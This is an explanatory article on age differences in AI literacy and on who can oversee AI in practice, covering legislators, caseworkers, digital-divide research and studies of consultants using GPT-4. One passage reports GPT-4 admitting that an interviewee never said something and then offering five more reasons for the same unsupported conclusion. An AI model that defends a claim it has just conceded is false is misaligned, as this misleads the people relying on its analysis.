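# Age gaps in AI literacy and who is able to oversee AI in practice

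## What AI literacy and AI oversight mean

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill to understand, use and critically evaluate AI systems. AI oversight means checking a system, or how people use it, with the power to correct, stop or sanction it. Older people use AI less than younger people and report less confidence with it, yet many of those who write laws, judge cases, run agencies and sit on company boards are older. Whether this weakens oversight depends on what each overseer lacks, which varies a good deal.

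Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to flag benefit claims for possible fraud, and three people have to judge it. A 70-year-old chairs the legislative committee that could restrict the system. She can summon the agency's director and demand documents, but she has hardly ever used an AI tool and does not know which documents to ask for. A 45-year-old caseworker reviews the flags. He knows the benefits rules and would spot most wrong flags if he read the whole file, but he has only a few minutes per claim, and his manager tracks how many cases he closes. A 25-year-old analyst uses chatbots every day and can read the system's error statistics. She has never handled a claim, so she can't tell whether an odd flag is a mistake, and nobody has to act on what she reports. A course on AI might help the chair, but it would do little for the caseworker, and the analyst would probably learn more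 from a month of handling claims.

### Using, understanding and evaluating AI

In *What is AI Literacy?*, Long and Magerko (2020), two researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reviewed 150 documents, including research papers, course syllabi and opinion polls. Their widely used definition describes AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people critically evaluate AI, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. They list 17 competencies, including recognizing which products contain AI and telling the problems AI handles well from those it handles badly. Others concern how the technology works, such as knowing that training examples affect a system's results, or that people choose and tune the model.

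Long and Magerko consider digital literacy, but not programming, a prerequisite for AI literacy, so people who struggle with computers start at a disadvantage. They also warn that common misconceptions about AI can lead to misdirected regulation, though they are referring to the public as a whole rather than any age group.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers (who develop systems), deployers (who use them under their own authority) and affected persons to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition takes account of each group's rights and obligations, so a hospital and its patients need different kinds of AI literacy. A public agency that runs a fraud detector is a deployer, but a legislator who only writes the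 rules for fraud detectors belongs to none of the three groups. The committee chair therefore falls outside the definition unless her office uses AI or an AI system affects her. The wording matters in practice because the Act attaches legal duties to the term.

Scholars disagree on whether AI literacy includes critical evaluation. *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026) places critical evaluation and the ability to govern AI among advanced competencies that people build on top of literacy. By that definition, a fully AI-literate official might still be unable to judge a system. The article cites Long and Magerko in support, although critical evaluation comes first in their definition, and it concedes that the field has no agreed definition. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) instead treats critical AI literacy as a dimension of AI literacy that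 goes beyond functional proficiency. *AI Literacy* (2026) examines four current teaching frameworks, including UNESCO's, and argues that all four treat learners as careful users of AI outputs, not as people with a say in the systems that produce them. The committee chair needs to learn how to influence those systems more than how to use their outputs carefully.

AI fluency, meaning ease and skill in using AI tools, is only one part of AI literacy, and people can have it without the other parts. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 people in the United States scenarios in which a fictional chatbot failed in one of 12 ways. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, in the developer's design choices or data collection. The researchers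 conclude that people can be competent users of generative AI and still not know how its makers' choices cause harm. An experienced user who can check a chatbot's writing well may therefore still be poorly prepared to regulate the company that made it.

AI literacy is also hard to measure. Researchers can ask people how able they are (self-report) or score their answers to questions and tasks (a performance test). *MAILS* (Carolus, Koch and colleagues, 2023) introduced a self-report questionnaire with separate scales for using, understanding and detecting AI, and tested it on 300 German-speaking adults with an average age of 32. Such questionnaires are cheap to run and can cover many skills, but they record what people believe about themselves. *Conditional Endorsement* (Das, Leduc and Guha, 2026) compared Canadian adults' ratings of their own performance on an international skills test with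 their actual scores. Confidence was only loosely related to proficiency, and at equal proficiency, men and university graduates were more likely to overrate themselves. The test covered reading, numeracy and problem solving, not AI, but the same caution applies to self-reported AI literacy. If older people report less confidence with AI, they may know less, or they may just be more modest about what they know.

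### Scrutinizing, contesting and governing

Oversight covers at least three jobs: checking an output before acting on it, contesting a decision already made, and governing a system across all the cases it handles.

| | Who does it | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrutinizing an output | Caseworkers, doctors, judges reading a risk score | The subject matter and the tool's typical errors | Permission to override | Seconds to hours per case | The case file, the output, some sign of how uncertain it is |
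| Contesting a decision | The affected person, relatives, lawyers, advocacy groups | That AI played a part, which rules applied, where to complain | A right to review and to a remedy | Weeks or months, often against a deadline | The data used, the reasons, comparable cases |
| Governing a system | Legislators, regulators, agency heads, boards, courts | How systems fail over many cases, which rules are enforceable | Power to set rules, demand documents, suspend or fine | Months to years | Error rates by group, audits, incident reports |

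Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to change the system or its effects, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and know what would reduce it. The other two are self-control, which includes being able to keep paying attention, and intentions that fit the role. AI literacy bears mainly on epistemic access, which also requires knowledge of the field in which the system operates. Even a highly AI-literate overseer can't stop a system with a stop button that doesn't work. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, argue that overseers without training, competence or authority can be worse than no overseers, because their presence makes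 the system look legitimate. This is a position paper and does not measure that effect.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar and gives the most detailed account of the steps in scrutinizing a single output. Its example is a tool that reads head scans and gives a probability of bleeding. The radiologist needs some cue that the tool is wrong, such as a bright patch that the score does not reflect (fresh blood shows up bright on these scans). She has to notice the cue and interpret it correctly. She must then be able to act, which takes permission, skill and willingness, and the action must be feasible at that moment. Oversight can fail at any of these points. A hidden cue is the designer's fault, and a missed one may come from a poor interface or a tired radiologist. Knowledge of AI and knowledge of medicine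 both help most with interpretation.

Contesting happens after a decision has been made. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition in which the people who can challenge an algorithmic decision include the system's own operators, the person affected and third parties. The researchers interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation and design, partly about a French welfare fraud detection algorithm much like the one imagined above. From the interviews, they distinguish courts from other channels, such as complaints, and individual challenges from collective ones. These distinctions matter for older claimants because a person who could never challenge an algorithmic decision alone may do well with the support of an advocacy group.

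Understanding a decision is also not enough to overturn it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, describes a loan applicant whom a lender turns down for "insufficient credit history". She knows the reason, but she cannot check the data, test whether a change would alter the result, or compare herself with similar applicants. Stewart lists five places where a challenge can break down:

- The person never learns why the decision went against them.
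- They get a reason but no evidence with which to test it.
- They have evidence but no forum that will hear it.
- The forum has no clear standards for deciding.
- They win, and nobody corrects the decision.

In Stewart's collection of 168 legal cases, parties who never obtained evidence about the system won 1 of the 11 cases that had reached an outcome. Those with at least partial access won 101 of 109. As Stewart says, the gap surely overstates the effect of access alone, because cases that reach court are a selected group. Still, four of the five breakdowns have nothing to do with how well the applicant understands AI.

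*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that when an official makes the final decision with a system's advice, the affected person also has to understand how the official used that advice. If the official set aside doubts because the system reported high confidence, the file may not show it.

Governing AI deals with patterns across cases. Gaube and colleagues separate systemic oversight, in which a developer might notice that a model's accuracy is drifting and retrain it, from compliance oversight, in which an officer enforces regulations and contracts. They treat the law as part of a broader layer of risk control around both. The committee chair works in that broader layer. She never sees individual flags, and asks instead how often the system is wrong, for whom, and who is accountable. Unlike the caseworker, she has staff and months to call witnesses.

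### Three levels of the digital divide

Research on AI literacy takes much of its vocabulary from older research on unequal access to technology. The Dutch sociologist Jan van Dijk distinguishes three cumulative levels of the digital divide, and *Digital inequalities in the sharing economy* gives the period when each became prominent. The first level concerns physical access to devices and a connection (1995 to 2003). The second concerns skills and patterns of use (from 2004). The third, which researchers identified from 2012 onward, concerns whether use brings benefits offline.

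A first-level gap in AI separates a retired person with no internet connection from a neighbour with a chatbot on her phone. A second-level gap appears when both have the chatbot but only one notices that a regulation it cites does not exist. A third-level gap appears when both ask it for help with a benefits appeal but only one uses the answer to win.

The idea of a second level goes back to the sociologist Eszter Hargittai. For *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2002), she watched 54 randomly selected internet users from a New Jersey county try to find five things online, with no time limit. Users in their twenties completed 4.67 tasks on average and took about 8 minutes in all, while those aged 70 and over completed 3.33 and took about 24 minutes. But the oldest group had only three members, and people in their sixties were quicker than people in their thirties. The newest users were also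 older on average, so the study cannot cleanly separate age from lack of practice. The civic task of finding a site that compared presidential candidates' views on abortion was the hardest overall, and only 61 percent completed it.

Later work makes "older people" look even less like a single group. Hargittai, Piper and Morris, in *From Internet Access to Internet Skills*, found considerable variation in internet know-how among older Americans. At the third level, Van Deursen and Helsper (2015), in *The third-level digital divide*, concluded that people of higher social status benefit more from the internet because of what they achieve with it, not how much they use it. A 70-year-old senator and a 70-year-old benefits claimant may type the same clumsy question into a chatbot, but the senator has people around her who will catch the mistake.

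The evidence on benefits is thinner for AI itself. Das and colleagues used language models to simulate 3,200 Canadians drawn from survey data, and had them rate their government's AI policies. Agents modelled on frequent users of digital technology rated the personal benefit in the upper half of the scale 63 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for agents modelled on people who had never used a digital device. The simulation can suggest questions for a real survey but can't replace one, and the underlying data stop at age 65.

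### How adoption research treats age

Two theories dominate the study of who takes up new technology. The American sociologist Everett Rogers set out the first in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He argued that an innovation spreads through a population along an S-shaped curve, and he sorted people by when they adopt it: innovators (the first 2.5 percent), early adopters (13.5 percent), the early majority (34 percent), the late majority (34 percent) and laggards (16 percent). In later editions, Rogers reviewed studies of age and found no consistent relation between it and early adoption, though readers often assume that laggards are old. Education and social status better distinguished early adopters from late ones.

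Rogers also distinguished knowing how to use an innovation from knowing the principles behind it. He observed that people can adopt an innovation without knowing the principles, but are then more likely to misuse it. His distinction is close to the one between AI fluency and AI literacy.

The second theory gives age a larger role. In *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (2003), Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues merged eight earlier models into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). They surveyed employees whose organizations were introducing new software. In the model, four things predict use: how useful people expect the technology to be, how much effort they expect it to take, whether people who matter to them think they should use it, and whether they have the equipment and support they need. The first three affect use by changing people's intention to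 use the technology, while equipment and support affect it directly.

Age enters UTAUT as a moderator, which means that it changes the strength of the other links. In a simplified form that leaves out gender, experience and whether use is compulsory:

intention = (a₁ + b₁ × age) × usefulness + (a₂ + b₂ × age) × ease + (a₃ + b₃ × age) × social influence

In the 2003 data b₁ was negative, so expected usefulness mattered more to younger workers. The other two coefficients were positive, so ease of use and other people's opinions mattered more to older workers. Support also had a stronger effect on older workers' actual use, especially as they gained experience. If the pattern holds for AI, a 70-year-old judge will be influenced less than a young clerk by hearing that a tool is powerful, and more by a colleague's example and by having a number to call when the tool fails. The sample included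 only employed people, so the model is weak evidence about retired people.

The two theories measure adoption, intention and use, rather than whether a person can judge a system. If the caseworker tries the fraud detector, finds that it keeps flagging people who have recently moved house, and stops using it, Rogers's scheme would count this as rejection and UTAUT as low intention, even though the caseworker did what an overseer should. Rogers criticized his own field for a "pro-innovation bias", the assumption that everyone ought to adopt an innovation. Some AI literacy scales also aim to predict use. Carolus and colleagues chose self-report partly because people's belief in their own ability predicts whether they will use a technology. This is a good reason to use self-report for forecasting use, but a weak one for using it to identify who can catch a mistake.

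### Two ways of misjudging a system

People who check automated advice can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Sterz and colleagues quote an older description of people using the system's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A radiologist shows automation bias if she signs off on a scan with a plainly visible bleed because the tool reported a low probability of bleeding.

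Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's advice even when the evidence favors following it. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In one of their experiments, participants used details from business students' applications to forecast how well the students would do, and could tie their bonus to either a statistical model's forecasts or human ones. Participants who had first seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecasters.

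Reducing one of these two errors, accepting faulty outputs and overriding sound ones, tends to increase the other. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, a branch of psychology that distinguishes between how well people can tell faulty outputs from sound ones and how readily they raise the alarm. If the fraud system makes 1,000 assessments and gets 100 wrong, a caseworker who accepts everything lets 100 errors through. A more suspicious colleague who overrides half the assessments at random catches 50 errors but spoils 450 correct assessments, which leaves 500 wrong, five times as many. Neither an older official's distrust of AI nor a younger official's ease with it is therefore evidence of good oversight.

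## The view that oversight bodies are too old to judge AI

In June 2023, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, told a technology conference that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. He joked that the Senate's median age was "about 142" and added, "This is not a tech-savvy group." Nextgov's *Congress ‘doesn’t know what the hell it’s doing’ in AI regulation* put the real figure at just over 65. Three years later, candidates were campaigning on the same criticism of Congress.

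In a debate before the Massachusetts Democratic primary of September 2026, Senator Ed Markey, 80, was asked whether he used AI platforms such as Claude or ChatGPT in his work. He said he used "whatever is inside of my iPhone or my iPad" and didn't know which companies that meant. His challenger, Representative Seth Moulton, 47, called this loose grasp of the technology "potentially disqualifying" and asked for "a new generation of leaders to regulate these technologies", as Willingham (2026) reported in *Senate challenger Moulton says Markey is too old for another term*. In Mississippi, Evan Turnage, a 33-year-old lawyer who challenged Representative Bennie Thompson, 78, argued that the era needs leaders who understand how social media and AI are changing life, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

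Two weeks after the Massachusetts vote, *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reported that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they had rarely or never used AI. "Heavens no," said Senator Roger Wicker, 75, who chairs the Armed Services Committee. The next day Rohan Patel, who runs the political group Majority Democrats, asked, "can regulating AI wait for the gerontocracy to catch up?" In *The Democratic Party Has a Death Problem*, Patel (2026) blames gerontocracy, or rule by the old, on a party culture that promotes people for time served.

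### The argument, premise by premise

Few of these people set out the whole argument. Put together, their remarks come to four premises and a conclusion.

| | Claim | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overseers are older than the public. | Who sits in legislatures, courts, agencies and boards, and what they know about AI |
| 2 | Older people know less about AI. | How large the age gap is and whether it will close |
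| 3 | Less knowledge of AI means worse oversight. | The view that using AI well is not the same as overseeing it; Whether knowing more about AI helps people catch its mistakes |
| 4 | Advisers do not make up for the missing knowledge. | The view that organizations oversee AI, not individuals |
| 5 | So oversight suffers. | What the evidence supports |

Overseers in the US Congress are clearly older than the public. Four in five senators are 55 or older, while half of registered voters are under 55, according to Leadership Now Project's *Congress needs a Succession Plan*.

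Most of the evidence about what older people know about AI measures how much they use it. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, in which 23 percent of Americans aged 65 and over used chatbots, compared with 66 percent of those under 30. *A Modern Day Sparta*, a 2025 essay in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, argues that people whose schooling ended in the 1950s or 60s will struggle to catch up on complex technical subjects. Its evidence from Congress is an anecdote about Representative Jay Obernolte, who was surprised at how much time he spent explaining to colleagues that the chief dangers of AI would not come from evil robots with red lasers for eyes. The essay doesn't give those colleagues' ages, and younger people may well have picked up the same idea from films. An average for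 the public is also a weak guide to what any one official knows, because officials have briefings and staff that most people their age lack.

This view depends mostly on the assumption that people who don't know AI will oversee it badly. An unnamed House Democrat told Otterbein and colleagues that "anyone who's overseeing this has to be someone who's a regular user". Rob Flaherty, a 35-year-old Democratic strategist, made the milder claim that politicians have to understand what AI can do before they can decide what to do about it. His claim is easier to defend, especially when the technology changes quickly. Senator Tim Kaine, 68, said the only AI use he was really familiar with was a tool that summarizes email chains and often gets them wrong. Someone who judged AI by that tool alone would badly underestimate it, and might write rules for clumsy software instead of the much more capable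 systems that need them.

But Kaine also said that he had read a lot about AI, which is another way to learn what it can do. Representative Frank Pallone, 74, went further and compared AI to heroin, which lawmakers can regulate without having taken it. The House Democrat's version of the premise requires AI fluency, while Flaherty's requires something closer to AI literacy. Evidence that older officials rarely use chatbots directly supports the complaint about fluency but only indirectly supports the one about literacy.

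People who hold this view also disagree about which mistakes ignorance produces. A Republican senator, speaking anonymously, told Otterbein and colleagues that low use of AI had contributed to several lawmakers' knee-jerk hostility to it. Others fear that lawmakers who don't understand AI will defer to the companies that sell it. Both could be true of different lawmakers, but a critic who says only that "oversight suffers" hasn't specified which mistake they mean. Better knowledge should lead to lighter rules if ignorance makes lawmakers too hostile, and to stricter rules if it makes them too deferential.

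An obvious reply to the argument so far is that legislators have advisers, which is why the fear of deference bears on the fourth premise. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, argues that they have too few independent ones. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1974 to give its members nonpartisan analysis of new technology, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests, and closed it in 1995. Six of the largest technology companies now employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* similarly argues that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap where Congress lacks technical literacy. It argues that legislators need enough literacy to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust, which the committee chair in the fraud-detection example does not have.

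Moran's facts support the premise about advisers but weaken its connection to age. A Congress of 40-year-olds would depend on lobbyists just as much if it had nobody else to ask. Moran proposes rebuilding the expert staff, which would work the same way whoever held the seats.

The five steps also depend on an unstated assumption that people now in office can't or won't learn. *A Modern Day Sparta* comes close to stating it. Some officials sound more willing. Representative Rosa DeLauro, 83, said she needed a "primer on AI" and that recent scares had made it more important to be engaged. The section "Whether training and legal duties produce capable overseers" covers whether such a primer would help. The section "The view that older people are shut out, and who manages to contest AI decisions" covers older people who are subject to AI decisions, for whom a lack of knowledge may matter in a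 different way.

### Those who will live longest with AI

Many of the same people also argue that those who will live longest with AI have the least say over it. This argument doesn't depend on how much anyone knows about AI.

Youth groups express this view most directly. In 2023 Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth group Encode Justice, helped organize an open letter asking congressional leaders and the White House to put more young people on AI oversight and advisory boards. "We deserve a seat at the table," she told TIME. The organizers of a Canadian youth assembly on AI wrote in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Gen(Z)AI Presents Policy Recommendations for AI and Online Harms Governance in Canada* (2026) that young people should be "architects of its governance". At a United Nations (2026) summit of more than 600 young people in New York in August, the UN's head of youth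 affairs, Felipe Paullier, complained that institutions tend to consult the young in a "tokenistic way at the end of a process". He wanted young people involved from the start.

The argument that older officials don't understand AI is easy to confuse with the argument that young people are underrepresented, because both are used to call for younger people in power. A Senate full of 80-year-old computer scientists would have technical knowledge but no young members. A younger senator would improve representation even if they had never used a chatbot. Training and better advisers can repair a lack of knowledge, but they don't give a young person a vote in committee.

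Samuel Moyn, a professor of law and history at Yale, offers a general reason why it should matter for policy that young people have that vote. In *Why we need to break the grip of 'oldigarchy'*, Moyn (2026) argues that societies ruled by the old let long-term problems such as public debt and climate change get worse, because people with less time ahead of them are tempted to avoid such problems. *A Modern Day Sparta* likewise says that older officeholders won't have to live through the policies they enact. If the same holds for AI, older people should be noticeably less worried than young people about its long-term effects.

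The Pew survey allows a rough test. Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 American adults how they expected AI to affect society and themselves over the next 20 years.

| Age | Society: negative | Society: positive | Society: not sure | Themselves: negative | Themselves: not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 48% | 14% | 8% | 37% | 12% |
| 30–49 | 39% | 17% | 12% | 30% | 17% |
| 50–64 | 38% | 18% | 12% | 28% | 19% |
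| 65+ | 35% | 15% | 21% | 28% | 29% |

(The remainder mostly expected good and bad in equal measure.)

Adults under 30 are more pessimistic than those 65 and over, as the argument predicts, but the older group is less sure rather than more optimistic. Leaving out people who answered "not sure", about 52 percent of adults under 30 and about 44 percent of those 65 and over expect AI to have a negative effect on society, so the gap shrinks from 13 points to 8. The age groups barely differ on the question closest to policy, with between 61 and 65 percent of each saying that AI is advancing too quickly. A legislature with the same age profile as the public would probably hear much the same message about speed as the present one does.

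The gap in outlook may still grow. In a later Pew survey, from June 2026, 52 percent of all adults were more concerned than excited about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that young adults' concern had continued to rise.

The February figures are also hard to reconcile with the anonymous senator's theory that people become hostile to AI because they don't use it, since the age group that uses chatbots most is the most pessimistic about them. However, a comparison between age groups can't show how using AI affects an individual. Young people might be pessimistic because they are looking for their first jobs.

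I would not read too much agreement into the answers about speed, either. 

People of all ages can think AI is moving too fast and still disagree about who should bear the burden of slowing it, or whether to protect pensions or entry-level jobs first. Pew didn't ask about those disagreements. Supporters of the representation argument can also reply that people are owed a say in the rules they will live under, even if they would have chosen the same rules, and no survey can settle whether that is true.

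Young people don't always want a young representative. Markey had the endorsement of both the High School Democrats and the College Democrats of America. Matt Kelly, who leads the College Democrats at a Massachusetts university, admitted to Willingham that the senator's answer about AI "wasn't a good answer", but cared more about Markey's push to regulate data centers. Markey led by 64.9 percent to 35.1 with about 96 percent of ballots counted, according to Lee (2026), in *80-Year-Old Sen. Ed Markey Holds Off Younger Challenger in Democratic Primary*. He won despite the poor answer, but the race involved much besides AI, so the result is little evidence of how voters weigh AI knowledge.

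### Age limits and other remedies

Moulton supports age limits for members of Congress, and so do several writers whose reasons have little to do with AI. The most complete short argument is *Age Limits Would Strengthen Congress* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. It proposes a constitutional amendment setting a maximum age, such as 80, and notes that 32 states and the District of Columbia already have age limits for judges. It cites a 2023 poll in which 82 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats favored limits for federal elected officials. Its reasons are representation, openings for new leaders and the risk of cognitive decline. It doesn't mention AI or any other technology, so it doesn't support the claim that older legislators are bad at overseeing AI.

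Moyn also calls age limits "a must", but doubts that the age of politicians is the main problem. By Moyn's figures, half of American primary voters are 65 or older and donors are even older, so younger politicians would have to please the same people.

Other proposals work through parties and elections. Patel wants Democrats to limit committee leaders to six years, as House Republicans have done since the 1990s, and to recruit candidates from outside politics. Patel's example is Luke Bronin, who beat Representative John Larson, 78, in a Connecticut primary by campaigning on generational change. *A Modern Day Sparta* suggests a maximum of three terms in the House and two in the Senate, and considers mental and physical competency tests. Such tests would detect dementia but not a lack of knowledge about AI.

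The main objection to age-based remedies is that age is a poor proxy for knowledge. Representative Don Beyer, 76, went back to school for a master's degree in machine learning. Representative Bobby Scott, 79, told Otterbein and colleagues that he uses AI every day, and Senator John Hickenlooper, 74, told them he uses it "for everything". House Speaker Mike Johnson, 54, said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used it. An age limit of 75 would remove Beyer and Scott but keep Johnson. A limit of 80, the Brennan Center's example, would keep Beyer, but also Wicker and Pallone.

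An age limit of 80 would not change much even if age were a better guide to AI literacy. Congress has 24 members aged 80 or over, out of 535 seats. If they use chatbots at the rate Pew found for people 65 and over (23 percent), and their replacements use them at the rate for people aged 30 to 49 (61 percent), the expected gain is 24 × (0.61 − 0.23), or about nine more chatbot users in Congress. Even if none of the 24 had ever used a chatbot and every replacement had, the share of users would rise by only 4.5 percentage points. The effect could be larger if the members who left chaired important committees, which is why Patel's proposal to limit committee leadership is better targeted than a general age limit.

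Some people object that age is a poor proxy for AI knowledge. Supporters of age limits can fairly reply that a birth date is easy to check and hard to dispute, whereas someone would have to write and mark a test of AI knowledge, and the companies under scrutiny would have a strong incentive to influence it. This makes age limits simpler to apply, but it doesn't show that they would select people who understand AI.

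Younger legislators often blame something other than age. Maxwell Frost, the youngest member of Congress, said at a hearing room discussion in April 2026 that he had no faith in "this institution" to set sensible limits on AI (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). He didn't mention his colleagues' ages. At a meeting of young state lawmakers that summer, the main complaint was that AI changes faster than legislatures can act (Mukherjee, *Keeping Pace with AI*, 2026). David Hogg, whose group funds young challengers to sitting Democrats, has said that the aim isn't to replace older members as such, because lawmakers of "all ages" are failing (quoted in Washington Examiner, *David Hogg says Democrats are ‘failing to meet the moment’*).

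Voters who want knowledge of AI can also select for it directly. In *Congress Will Not Regulate AI Without New Leadership* (Karl for Congress, 2025), a congressional candidate blames "establishment politicians who don't understand the technologies shaping our world" and presents himself as having the expertise they lack. He has worked as a computer scientist for more than 25 years, so he is probably not very young.

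## The view that using AI well is not the same as overseeing it

Several researchers who study work and the professions argue that catching an AI's wrong outputs takes expertise in the field where people use it, and that this expertise comes mostly from years of doing the job. The heaviest users and the best overseers may therefore be different people, often of different ages. These researchers disagree with candidates who call for younger overseers, who usually assume that people who use AI a lot can also judge it.

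The analyst in the fraud-detection example uses chatbots every day but can't tell whether an odd flag is a mistake, whereas the caseworker would spot most wrong flags if he had time to read the files.

There is more evidence that familiarity with a technology isn't enough for good oversight than that long experience is enough. Some of the evidence on experience suggests the opposite.

### What 78 junior consultants advised

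The main study behind this view is *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI* (2024), by Kate Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf of Warwick Business School and six colleagues. It grew out of a field experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, in which consultants used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to advise a fictional clothing company. They had to recommend which of the company's brands to invest in, based on its financial data and interviews with its staff.

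In July and August 2023, the researchers interviewed 78 junior consultants who had taken part and had one or two years' experience. According to MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues*, they asked whether the juniors could imagine their use of AI causing problems with their managers, and how to deal with those problems. "Managers" meant people with at least five years' experience.

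The juniors expected managers to worry that AI's answers would be inaccurate, impossible to explain, or unsuited to the client's situation, and that staff would stop checking them. They saw these problems as real, but expected managers to overestimate how hard they were to solve. Kellogg and Lifshitz-Assaf compared the juniors' remedies with what generative AI specialists recommended at the time. They gave examples in *Why Younger Workers Teaching Generative AI Can Be Risky*, an interview with SHRM, an association for human resources managers.

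| Worry | Juniors' remedy | Experts' remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answers | Managers review the prompts and responses | Test the model on each subtask, monitor its answers, choose a model that links to sources |
| Answers nobody can explain | Explain the model's logic to managers | Don't use the model where the work requires an explanation |
| Answers that don't fit the client | Use AI only where context doesn't matter | Connect the model to the relevant documents |
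| Staff who stop checking | Train them to take ownership of their work | Change the interface so that it shows uncertainty |

The researchers concluded that the juniors didn't understand the technology deeply, and that they tried to change people's habits when they should have changed the system. The juniors also thought about one project at a time, while the experts looked at the whole organization and its dealings with AI developers. MIT Sloan's *No shortcuts for Generative AI Upskilling* (2024) gives examples of such wider measures: a channel for reporting incidents and a demand that developers document the quality of their data.

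The juniors overestimated GPT-4's accuracy but underestimated how well it could use background material. Some also gave in too easily after challenging its answers. Kellogg described consultants asking GPT-4 whether an interviewee had really favored the women's brand. Its reply would contain an apology and an acknowledgment that the person had said no such thing, followed by five more reasons for the same conclusion.

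Lifshitz-Assaf added that GPT-4 improved the consultants' writing whether or not their recommendation was right. This makes a manager's job harder, because a muddled argument used to be a sign of muddled analysis. To check whether a polished recommendation is sound, a manager may have to go back to the interviews, which takes time and expertise.

This early study supports only part of the claim. It tested no seniors, so it can't show that the managers would have given better advice. The juniors also had little prior experience with generative AI, which makes them poor stand-ins for people who have now used it daily for three years. They were asked about problems with their own managers, which probably led them to talk about habits within the team, so part of the difference between the juniors and the experts may come from the question.

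The experts' advice is also hard to reconcile with the idea that experienced professionals should catch AI's mistakes. Kellogg said that experts would call it unrealistic to rely on people to double-check accuracy, because managers could never review every prompt and response. By that reasoning, a reviewer of any age is not much of a safeguard if the system around them is badly designed.

A more recent study of software developers, *From Junior to Senior* (2026), does include seniors. It concludes that they formed basic instincts before AI that they still need to steer it. It quotes one junior who has never worked without AI and so has no "point of comparison". Seniors also complained about juniors who report a problem without investigating its cause. This fits the view well, but the evidence comes partly from seniors describing their own value. A stronger test would give both groups the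 same faulty code and count the errors each found.

### When juniors teach seniors

Kellogg and colleagues presented their result as a break with earlier research, in which juniors often taught seniors to use new tools. Juniors are closer to the daily work, less attached to the old technology, and not embarrassed to look like beginners. The main obstacle in the earlier studies was that seniors felt their status was under threat. In a passage that VentureBeat quotes, the researchers wrote that with generative AI, juniors "might not be the best source of expertise."

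One of the earlier studies they cite, as Roberto (2024) notes on his management blog, is the sociologist Stephen Barley's work on radiology departments. In a study published in 1986, Barley watched two Massachusetts hospitals start using CT scanners. Some of the technologists had worked with such scanners before, and they sometimes had to teach radiologists who hadn't, and who ranked well above them, what the images showed. Both sides found this awkward, and the technologists often disguised their teaching. The two departments ended up dividing the work differently, although they used the same kind of scanner.

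Barley's findings and Kellogg's may be compatible. Barley's technologists were junior in rank but already knew the scanner, whereas Kellogg's consultants were both junior and new to GPT-4. Seniors can learn a lot from a junior who knows the tool well. A young analyst who has spent three years testing where chatbots fail is closer to Barley's technologists than to the consultants of 2023.

Kellogg herself doesn't want to stop juniors from teaching. She told SHRM that people should "absolutely" learn from their peers, as long as leaders don't hand over their responsibility for the system. The University of California, Santa Barbara's *Inverted apprenticeships* presents the university's research on seniors who learn new technology by working with novices. It advises leaders to reward the seniors for learning and warns that these arrangements work less well when leaders can't decide whether to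 adopt the tool.

### Digital natives

The belief that young people understand technology because they grew up with it predates generative AI. In 2001 the American education writer Marc Prensky called students who had grown up with computers and video games "digital natives". He called their teachers "digital immigrants", who he said would always keep an "accent". He argued that schools had to change because these students thought differently.

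Researchers who looked for such a generation mostly didn't find one. Sue Bennett, Karl Maton and Lisa Kervin reviewed the evidence in 2008 and found that young people's skills varied far too much to support Prensky's claim. Eszter Hargittai surveyed 1,060 first-year students at a Chicago university. Nearly all of them had grown up with the internet, yet those with better-educated parents reported knowing considerably more about it.

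Performance tests have produced less favorable results. The International Computer and Information Literacy Study of 2018 gave computer tasks to more than 46,000 eighth graders in a dozen countries. Only about 2 percent reached the top level, which requires students to critically judge the information they find.

These studies contradict the idea that growing up with a technology is enough to understand it. But most tested only young people, so they don't show that older people understand it better. A 14-year-old who can't judge a website may still do better than her grandfather. Younger people use AI more, but this doesn't necessarily make them good teachers, as The Decoder notes in its report on Kellogg's study.

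### Whether AI erodes the skill to check it

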